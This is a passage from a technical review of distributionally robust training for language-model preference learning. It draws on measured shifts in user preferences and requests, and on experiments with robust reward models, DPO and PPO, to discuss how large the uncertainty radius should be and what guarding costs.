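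This correction removes everything the models have in common, including any general move to harder requests. It therefore shows that the drift was shared, but not that the judges caused it. The corrected figure would also be the wrong one to report to someone who wants to know how satisfied users are. If people's needs have grown, they are less satisfied, regardless of how they rate last year's model.

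The ranking was flat in 2024 but may have moved before then. In the early months of the data, the stronger model's share fell to as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 points below. Few people voted in those early months, and they judged a small set of models, so the drop may be an artifact of the sample. If the drop was real, choices between answers moved by 0.094 in total variation distance within months, more than the 0.078 for the fourteen pairs.

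Changes can also cancel out in an average. If the stronger model's share rose five points in half the pairs and fell five points in the other half, the overall share would stay the same, although the distance for every pair would be 0.05. "Stronger" also covers many qualities. The algebra pupils could come to prefer hints to full solutions and still choose the stronger model just as often, provided it is better at both.

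### Changes of mind and inconsistent answers

Someone who picks the short answer in March and the long one in April may have changed their mind or may never have had a firm view. Only a change of mind justifies a larger radius, because the original comparisons already include people's usual inconsistency.

Inconsistency in individual users and a shift in the population's preferences can look very different in the data. Suppose every user picks short answers 80% of the time, at random. Two verdicts from the same person will disagree 32% of the time, but short answers still win 80% overall, so the distance between one month and the next is zero. Now suppose users are perfectly consistent, except that 5% of them switch permanently from short answers to long ones. Only 5% of repeated verdicts disagree, but the population has moved by 0.05.

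Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people contradict themselves when deciding which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants were given facts such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents and life years gained. Each session had 60 choices. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a new order so that participants wouldn't recognize them. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Those who did all five took a little over eight days on average.

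Depending on the scenario, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time. The rate was lowest when nearly all the facts favored one patient and higher when some facts favored each. A rate of 20% is high, since someone who tossed a coin for all six showings in three sessions would depart from their majority choice only about 34% of the time, because the majority is determined after the tosses.

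People can also be inconsistent within minutes, before their preferences have had time to drift. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), participants talked to four chatbots, then rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and separately ranked the four. The highest-rated chatbot was also ranked first in only 68.8% of cases.

Comparing disagreement within a session to disagreement between sessions would isolate real change. If two answers from the same session differ 20% of the time and two answers a week apart differ 23% of the time, the extra three points are evidence of change. Keswani and colleagues' study design allows this comparison, but the 6% to 20% range combines repeats within and between sessions.

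Other evidence for change comes from statistical models fitted to each person's choices in each session. The models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, but the rank correlation was only −0.12, so time accounts for about 1% of the variation. People differed widely. The 153 participants who were least stable on both measures kept changing the weight they gave to each fact, and predictions of their choices had an error rate 16 points higher than for the 147 most stable participants. Predictions from models trained on the first session also got worse with time. Each doubling of the number of questions since training added about 0.8 points of error in the least stable group and 0.4 in the most stable.

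The more stable participants changed too, by relying more and more on the fact that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they really thought, or got tired and taken a shortcut. A developer would want to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone don't show which it is.

Using 20% as a radius would guard a second time against noise that is already in the training data. The mistake is easy to make, especially because 20% is also the largest share of reversed verdicts that Jian and Yang allowed for in TPO. The study covers about eight days of hypothetical decisions about kidneys, and it includes no figure for how far the group as a whole moved.

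### What preferences from 2023 were worth in 2025

A more direct approach is to train a model on people's old preferences and later ask them what they think of it. In a 2023 study called PRISM, 1,500 people rated chatbot answers and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. Kirk and colleagues brought 530 of them back in September 2025, about 22 months later.

By then they had trained Llama 3.1, a small open model, on everyone's 2023 ratings with DPO. A second version also learned a short code for each person to adapt to individual tastes. In blind comparisons, participants judged these two against the original Llama and a Llama whose instructions included a written description of the participant.

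| Model | Preferred after one answer | Average rating compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's 2023 ratings plus a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Everyone's 2023 ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Written description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

So the old preferences still helped. The model trained on everyone's ratings would beat the original about 57% of the time in a head-to-head comparison. The advantage was about as large in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a topic the 2023 study hadn't assigned.

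The experiment can't show how much the old ratings had lost, because it didn't include a third model trained on ratings from 2025. Length also complicates the result. The trained models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original, and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, the extra length alone would multiply the odds by 1.25, close to the 1.31 measured for the model trained on everyone's ratings. The preferences that lasted from 2023 may have been mostly a liking for longer answers. The version with personal codes kept a significant lead after adjustment for length, which suggests that some individual tastes lasted as well.

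Kirk and colleagues also showed participants the descriptions of good AI behavior each had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that theirs still represented their preferences. But 46.8% made changes when invited to, usually small ones. Of 20 themes in these descriptions, such as honesty or politeness, only the wish for guidance tailored to the individual became significantly more common. It rose from 42.2% to 49.8% of people, a distance of at least 0.076 over 22 months.

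This stability is striking because the share of the same people who used a language model daily rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025. But people tend to stand by their own words when they see them again, and few would take back a wish for honest and unbiased answers. Two people can also agree on "be concise" and still disagree about whether a particular answer is too long. The views of the 970 people who didn't come back are unknown.

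Some data on individual users point the other way. Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *WASP*, built a system that keeps updating a small personal add-on to a language model as a user writes more. To check whether this was worth doing, they gave a model one batch of a person's earlier writing and measured how well it predicted that person's later writing. The table shows the improvement over having no earlier writing at all, in cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the actual text:

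| Earlier writing given to the model | Amazon product reviews | Abstracts of research papers |
|---|---|---|
| The person's most recent batch | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| A random earlier batch | 0.049 | 0.006 |
| The person's oldest batch | 0.026 | −0.007 |
| A batch from someone else | −0.016 | −0.012 |

The oldest batch of history was about a third as useful as the newest for reviews, and slightly worse than no history for abstracts. That is a steep loss, but these are texts people wrote themselves, not their judgments of an AI's answers. A researcher who changes fields will use new words without any change in taste, and a shopper who buys a tent after a toaster will write a different review. The loss therefore looks more like prompt shift than preference shift. The figures also can't be converted into a radius, because they measure how useful the history is, not how much of the population has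 moved.

Updating the system after each batch had a modest benefit. On a common measure of word overlap with what the person actually wrote, the updated version scored 0.336 on reviews and 0.405 on abstracts, compared with 0.329 and 0.401 for a version without these updates.

### New users and new requests

The largest changes on record are in what people ask for. The share of ChatGPT use unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. This is a total variation distance of at least 0.20, a KL divergence of 0.084 or a chi-square divergence of 0.16. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* rounds the non-work share to about 70% and adds that both kinds of use were growing, so the share rose because non-work use grew faster.

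Tech.co suggests that people may have come for help at work and later found personal uses, or that different people may have joined. There is evidence that the users changed. TechSpot reported that 37% had typically feminine first names in January 2024. By the middle of 2025 women outnumbered men, a shift of at least 13 percentage points in about 18 months.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes a further rise in the share of users with typically feminine names, along with growth across age groups and in more countries. By June, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) had reported that people used the product for a wider range of tasks over time. These figures cover only consumer plans, so the users of an assistant sold to law firms, for example, may not have changed in the same way.

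A distance of 0.20 is above the 0.175 at which the two-group developer would switch to medium answers, and it equals the largest group radius that Jian and Yang tried. But a change in the mix does harm only to the extent that the groups' preferences differ. Suppose short answers score 0.9 for work requests and 0.7 for personal ones. When personal requests grow from 53% to 73%, average satisfaction falls from 0.794 to 0.754. This loss of 0.04 is the shift (0.20) times the gap between the two scores (0.2).

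### Putting the changes on one scale

| What changed | Size of the change | Period | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" votes, fourteen pairs | 15.5% to 23.3% | About 5 months | At least 0.078 |
| Stronger model's share of wins, 2024 | No trend | 7 months | About 0, with an interval up to 0.019 |
| Stronger model's share of wins, 2023 | Down by up to 9.4 points | Less than a year | Up to 0.094, from few votes |
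| People who want tailored guidance | 42.2% to 49.8% | 22 months | At least 0.076 |
| ChatGPT use unrelated to work | 53% to 73% | 12 months | At least 0.20 |
| ChatGPT users with feminine names | 37% to over 50% | About 18 months | At least 0.13 |

The figures cover different periods, so a developer would have to adjust each one to the time between their own training data and the next update. They would also have to match each figure to the right radius. The two ChatGPT rows apply to a radius for group shares or requests, and the two rows on wins apply to a radius for verdicts. The first row applies to neither, because it describes a standard that comparison data don't record. A developer who used all six numbers to set the size of one ball around the training data would guard against a 20-point reversal of preferences based on evidence about requests.

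The distances are given as "at least" because most of these measurements use only two categories. If ChatGPT's personal use shifted from recipes to health advice, for example, the split between work and non-work use wouldn't show it. More categories would reveal more movement, but in a small survey they also add noise. If 1,000 people each name one of 20 equally popular themes, and another 1,000 do the same a year later, sampling error alone will produce a distance of about 0.08, which is as large as the drift in "both are bad" votes. A developer who runs such a survey should first work out what distance to expect if nothing has changed, and count only the excess as movement.

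### Measurements still missing

None of these studies asked the same people to judge the same saved answers a year or more apart. Chatbot Arena has the same models but new requests, PRISM-X has the same people but new answers, and the kidney study has the same people and the same choices but lasted only days. Chen and colleagues call for a panel that rates the same saved answers at intervals.

Such a panel could judge each pair twice in the first week, to measure noise, and again after six and twelve months. It should record both which answer people prefer and whether either is acceptable. For a single pair that splits people evenly, distinguishing a change of two percentage points from sampling error would take a separate sample of about 4,800 people in each round. Bringing back the same people, or averaging over many pairs of the same kind, would considerably reduce that number. The developer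 of the algebra assistant could group all the pairs that set a hint against a full solution and check whether pupils' preferences were changing.

The best data on choices between answers are also getting old. The Arena votes end in August 2024 and come from people who enjoy comparing chatbots for free. Since then, these voters' standards may have kept rising at the same pace or leveled off. A more varied public has also started using chatbots, and there are good figures on what these newer users ask. OpenAI now breaks down ChatGPT messages by topic, age and type of first name, with data up to September 2026. To set a radius for verdicts, a developer would also need to know which answers each of those groups prefers.

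## What guarding gains and what it costs

A developer with a good estimate of the coming shift still has to decide whether guarding against it is worth the loss in today's performance. In the two-group example, guarding lowers performance by 0.14 if nothing changes and raises it by 0.10 if group B grows to half the users. For real models, the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train the same model repeatedly, with more guarding each time. In the most detailed of these experiments, a little guarding made almost no difference to reward models, while heavy guarding ruined many of them.

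### How the worst case enters training

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a public collection, and limited the shift by total variation distance. Finding the worst distribution over all the data at every step would take too long, so they look for it within each small batch. For a batch with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, they choose the weights q that

maximize Σ qᵢℓᵢ, with q within distance ρ of equal weights

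and then take an ordinary training step on the weighted comparisons. The solution takes a total weight of ρ from the comparisons with the lowest losses and gives it all to the one with the highest loss.

The reward-model runs put 16 comparisons at a time on each processor, so each comparison starts with a weight of 0.0625. At ρ = 0.2, the hardest comparison gets a weight of 0.26 and the three easiest get 0. At ρ = 0.4, the hardest gets 0.46 and the six easiest get 0. At ρ = 1, the model learns only from the hardest comparison.

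A comparison may be hard because it involves an unusual kind of request, in which case the developer wants the extra weight, or because someone clicked on the wrong answer. A good reward model has some of its highest losses on these mistakes. If 10% of verdicts are wrong, 81% of batches of 16 contain at least one error, so at ρ = 1 a model that had already learned the right ranking would train mostly on errors from then on.

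### Reward models as the radius grows

The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model picks the better of two answers. The second column gives means over five runs, with standard errors.

| Radius (ρ) | 2 billion parameters, five runs | 2 billion parameters, a single run | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 72.7 | 77.6 |
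| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 73.3 | 78.8 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 74.6 | 69.1 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 ± 4.6 | 71.8 | 66.8 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 ± 5.3 | 73.3 | 63.2 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 73.4 | 66.4 |

The gain of 0.6 points at ρ = 0.2 is no larger than its standard error. Mandal and colleagues also found the best radius by comparing scores on the benchmark itself, so a developer who had to choose in advance should expect a smaller gain. They emphasize the reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4%. That rise is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence when it is the largest of several changes. On difficult chat questions, accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.5%, a drop of about three and a half standard errors. The larger model did not improve on average at any radius.

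The loss at ρ = 0.4 is much clearer, at 11 points. It does not appear in the single run, so a developer who had trained only that one model per radius would have picked 0.4, where the average result is far worse than with no guarding. At ρ = 1.0, the standard error of 8.7 over five runs implies a standard deviation of about 19 points between runs, so some failed badly and others may have been fine. Each reward model took about six hours to train on eight H100 processors, so five runs at each of seven radii would take almost nine days.

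### Why accuracy drops so suddenly

The size of the drop makes sense given how many verdicts a reward model gets wrong. Without guarding, the smaller model predicted 76.5% of held-out verdicts in Unified-Feedback correctly and mispredicted the other 23.5%. A mispredicted verdict always has a higher loss than a correctly predicted one, so the worst case moves weight toward the mispredicted verdicts, raising their total weight to 0.235 + ρ.

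Suppose, for simplicity, that the model puts the same score gap between the two answers in every comparison. The gap with the lowest worst-case loss is then

log( (0.765 − ρ) / (0.235 + ρ) )

The gap between the two answers' scores is 1.18 without guarding, 0.26 at ρ = 0.2 and zero at ρ = 0.265. Beyond that radius, more than half the weight is on verdicts the model gets wrong, and the most robust reward model gives both answers the same score. That model can't be badly wrong about anyone's preferences, but it is useless for training a language model.

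Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a model can still rank answers correctly when the gaps between their scores are tiny. This may be why some runs didn't fail at large radii. But chance can easily reverse tiny gaps. In single runs on two filtered versions of the data, the score collapsed at ρ = 0.6 on one version and didn't fall far until ρ = 1.0 on the other. The critical radius is therefore better read as the point where failure becomes a risk.

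A similar calculation for chi-square divergence, with the factor of one half that Mandal and colleagues use, gives a critical radius of at least 0.18. In a single run with this divergence, the score was 74.5% at a radius of 0.2, 67.5% at 0.3 and 56.5% at 0.4.

For a reward model trained with total variation distance, this suggests that held-out accuracy minus 50 percentage points is a rough upper limit on the radius, regardless of how much users will change. If people disagree so much that the best reward model predicts only 60% of verdicts, a radius above 0.1 is dangerous, even if the developer has good reason to expect a shift of 0.2.

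### Other kinds of training tolerate more

Mandal and colleagues also trained language models, both with DPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model. For PPO, they used the same radius for the reward model and the language model. The tests counted how often each model favored the answer that people preferred, on held-out Unified-Feedback data and on two other collections, HHH Alignment and MT-Bench. These are the results for the smaller model, in percent:

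| Training | Test data | No guarding | Best result | ρ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | HHH Alignment | 66.9 | 68.1 at ρ = 0.1 | 66.4 |
| PPO | MT-Bench | 59.9 | 61.6 at ρ = 0.1 | 59.6 |
| DPO | HHH Alignment | 69.2 | 70.6 at ρ = 0.8 | 64.5 |
| DPO | MT-Bench | 61.1 | 64.4 at ρ = 0.4 | 62.5 |
| DPO | Unified-Feedback | 60.9 | 64.5 at ρ = 1.0 | 64.5 |

The best radius for PPO was half the best one for reward models. For DPO it was two to five times as large, and the 7-billion-parameter model gained even more, going from 75.5% to 80.6% on HHH Alignment at ρ = 0.4. A developer therefore can't copy a radius from one kind of training to another, even with the same data and the same distance.

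In the last row, DPO improved by 3.6 points on data from the collection it was trained on, which protection against shift can't explain. The models saw the data only once, so extra weight on hard comparisons may have helped them learn faster. If so, some of the gain on the other two collections probably has the same cause, and a longer run of ordinary DPO might have achieved it too.

DPO is also an exception to the rough limit for reward models. It got 61% of held-out comparisons right, so by that limit it should have been at risk above a radius of 0.11. It may have avoided this because DPO starts from a working language model, and a single pass through the data doesn't change that model much.

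### Robust DPO when preferences change

Xu and colleagues aimed at preference shift and developed two versions of robust DPO. The Wasserstein version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

DPO loss + ρ · √( average of ‖∇ℓ(z)‖² )

Here ∇ℓ(z) measures how quickly the loss changes when the example z changes slightly. The penalty approximates the true worst case when the radius ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which is the size of a sampling error. A developer who raises ρ to cover a large change in users is using the formula outside the range where this result applies.

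The KL version weights each comparison in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ). At a temperature of τ = 0.1, a comparison whose loss is 0.02 higher than another's gets 1.2 times the weight. At τ = 0.005, the smallest reported value, it gets 55 times the weight. Training can then depend on a few comparisons, much as it does with a large total variation radius.

Both versions also have weaker statistical guarantees than ordinary DPO. For a simple class of models, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the robust model's parameters shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/4) with sample size n, compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO. By these bounds, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could close the gap.

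Xu and colleagues' clearest test of preference shift used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a classifier that scored texts for emotions such as anger and fear. The training preferences came from a mixture of two scores, mostly fear with a little anger. The researchers then moved the mixture toward anger and measured how well each model's texts satisfied the new preferences. Ordinary DPO did slightly better than both robust versions when the mixture stayed close to the original, but its results fell sharply as anger gained weight. The robust versions stayed stable and did much better than DPO once the preferences had moved, which is the trade-off the theory predicts.

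In a second test, a 1-billion-parameter model was trained on pairs of qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and its answers were judged on five measures, including qualities absent from the training preferences. Both robust versions did better than DPO on all five.

The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. For each request, a reward model scored ten answers, and the training data paired the best with the worst. Xu and colleagues then ran six standard tests of ability, with these scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

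| Test | Ordinary DPO | KL version, τ = 0.01 | KL version, τ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Mixed hard tasks | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Multistep reasoning | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Broad knowledge | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The robust models were much better at mathematics and following instructions but clearly worse at multistep reasoning. It is unclear how much of this is due to shift. With ordinary DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.03 in mathematics, below the 1-billion-parameter model's 0.08, which suggests that ordinary training had damaged the larger model. The comparison doesn't include the model before training, so part of the robust version's advantage may come from avoiding that damage. The six tests also measure abilities, not whether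 users with different tastes like the answers.

The paper gives no rule for choosing ρ or τ. Xu and colleagues used temperatures of 0.05 and 0.1 for the smallest model and 0.005 and 0.01 for the largest. Lowering the temperature improved instruction following in the smallest model but reduced it in the largest. In all their preference tests, a reward model or classifier supplied both the old and new preferences, so the researchers chose the direction and size of the shifts. Real users' preferences might change in a way that no mixture of the original scores describes.

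### When the size of the disturbance is known

To test whether the right radius depends on the size of the shift, a researcher has to control the shift and vary both. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test in offline reinforcement learning, where a controller for a machine learns from recorded data without trial runs. The method first fits a simulator to the recorded data, then trains the controller against the worst simulator within a given KL divergence of the fitted one.

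One experiment tested five radii, from 1 to 50, on a simulated one-legged robot with random noise equal to 5%, 10% or 20% of each movement. A small radius was enough at 5% noise. At 20%, a radius of 1 gave worse results, and raising it to 20 or 50 restored performance. The best radius grew with the noise, as the theory predicts.

The main experiments used a fixed radius of 10 and compared the proposed controller with others on nine tasks. A score of 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 to an expert.

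| Controller | Without noise | With 5% noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New robust method | 92.8 | 93.4 | +0.6 |
| MOBILE (best standard method) | 95.9 | 85.3 | −10.6 |
| RAMBO (earlier robust method) | 82.7 | 66.0 | −16.7 |

The new method scores 3.1 points lower than MOBILE without noise and 8.1 points higher with it, so its expected score is higher if noise is at least 28% likely. But this compares two different algorithms, not one algorithm with and without guarding. RAMBO also trains against a worst-case simulator, and it did worse than MOBILE in both conditions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to RAMBO updating the controller and the simulator in turn, as if neither reacted to the other. A robust method may therefore fail because its procedure for finding the worst case is poor, even if its radius is reasonable.

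*Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) simulates choosing sites for an experiment so that its results apply to a different population later. With no drift, the robust method did slightly worse than the best alternative, with an average error of 0.40 test-score points compared with 0.37. It did much better with a drift of 1 (1.22 compared with 3.83) and a drift of 3 (2.61 compared with 8.97). However, the robust method received the correct drift in every case, including when it was zero, so the 0.03-point loss doesn't show what a developer would lose by guarding against a drift of 3 that didn't occur.

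### Shifts that nobody designed

DRO's record is less encouraging outside simulations. Real shifts do harm performance. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) cites significant drops even for leading models in image recognition, language modeling and question answering. But it is unclear whether DRO reduces the harm. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that researchers had found DRO methods ineffective against real shifts in tabular data, the rows and columns typical of medical or financial records. On the animal photographs described earlier, worst-group DRO did worse than ordinary training when tested on cameras absent from the training data.

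The tabular result matters here because that work concerns shifts in which the same inputs start to have different outcomes, as happens when preferences shift. Methods that only reweight old examples, such as the KL version of DPO, can simulate a future in which more pupils prefer hints, but not one in which pupils have a preference that no earlier pupil expressed.

Researchers have only recently begun to test this systematically. Li and colleagues mention a 2026 benchmark by Wang, Liu, Cui and Namkoong that compares DRO methods under several types of shift. They note that theory has lagged behind such tests, because most guarantees cover either an unchanged population or the worst case. These benchmarks use tabular data, so they are indirect evidence about how people judge a chatbot's answers.

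### Too large, or badly shaped?

Critics of DRO say results like these prove that preparing for the worst case is too conservative. Many defenders reply that the uncertainty sets contained the wrong distributions and that better-shaped sets of the same size would have worked.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) provides good evidence for the defenders' view. It compares standard KL and Wasserstein sets with a set built by a diffusion model, which learns to produce realistic data. The standard sets improved results by 36.1% and 24.0%, and the diffusion-based set did better than either. The paper proposes that this is because a KL set can't include anything absent from the training data, while a Wasserstein set can include extreme cases that would never occur. It adds that Wasserstein problems are hard to solve and often need rough approximations,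 so the shape of the set may not fully explain the weaker result.

A badly shaped set can also give no protection. In the two-product shop that Li and colleagues simulated, a Wasserstein set with no further restrictions leads to the same orders as ordinary training, whatever its radius. DRO changed the orders only after they limited the set to changes in average demand. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* also lists a badly specified cost of moving between examples among the choices that can make a method fail.

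The size of the uncertainty set matters as well as its shape. The set in the two-group example has an ideal shape, since it contains only changes in the two groups' shares, but a radius of 0.3 still lowers satisfaction by 0.14 if the shares don't change. The set in the two-product shop contained only plausible changes in demand, yet DRO did worse than ordinary ordering when the radius was far too large and demand rose for the less protected product. Li and colleagues explain that real shifts often don't go in the worst direction, so a larger set sacrifices performance to guard in directions where no shift occurs.

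The collapse of the reward models fits both views. A radius of 0.4 was too large for data in which almost a quarter of verdicts contradicted the model. The set was also badly shaped, because it let all the added weight fall on one comparison, possibly a mislabeled one. If only whole groups of users could gain weight, as in the structured sets described earlier, a single wrong click would have little influence, and the same radius might do no harm. The defenders are probably right that a developer should fix the shape first, because no radius makes a badly shaped set work well, but the critics' point about the radius still applies afterward.

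### What an unsure developer should do

The gain from guarding can't exceed the damage the shift would have done, but the harm from guarding can keep growing with the radius. In the ten-store simulation by Li and colleagues, for example, when stock was cheap, DRO ordered so much of it that the cost of emergency orders and transfers between stores fell almost to zero, so assuming an even larger shift could save almost nothing more.

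Setting the radius too low was safer than setting it too high in the two-product shop, where DRO with a small radius performed about as well as ordinary ordering or better. For the reward models of Mandal and colleagues, accuracy was 0.6 points higher than with no guarding at ρ = 0.2, but 11.3 points lower at ρ = 0.4. With those figures, a developer who aims for ρ = 0.2 but has a 5% chance of ending up at 0.4 would gain almost nothing on average.

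An unsure developer should start with a small radius, train several models at each setting, and look at the worst run as well as the average. For a reward model guarded with total variation distance, the radius should stay well below the margin by which held-out accuracy exceeds 50%. If the developer expects a larger shift than that radius covers, it would be better to collect comparisons from likely future users than to raise the radius further.

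A larger radius is easiest to justify when the developer knows what kind of disturbance to expect and a failure would be much worse than a small loss in everyday performance. The robot controllers met both conditions, since sensor noise is easy to describe and a fall is a complete failure. A chatbot developer rarely knows as much about next year's users, and most of those users would tolerate answers that are slightly too short.
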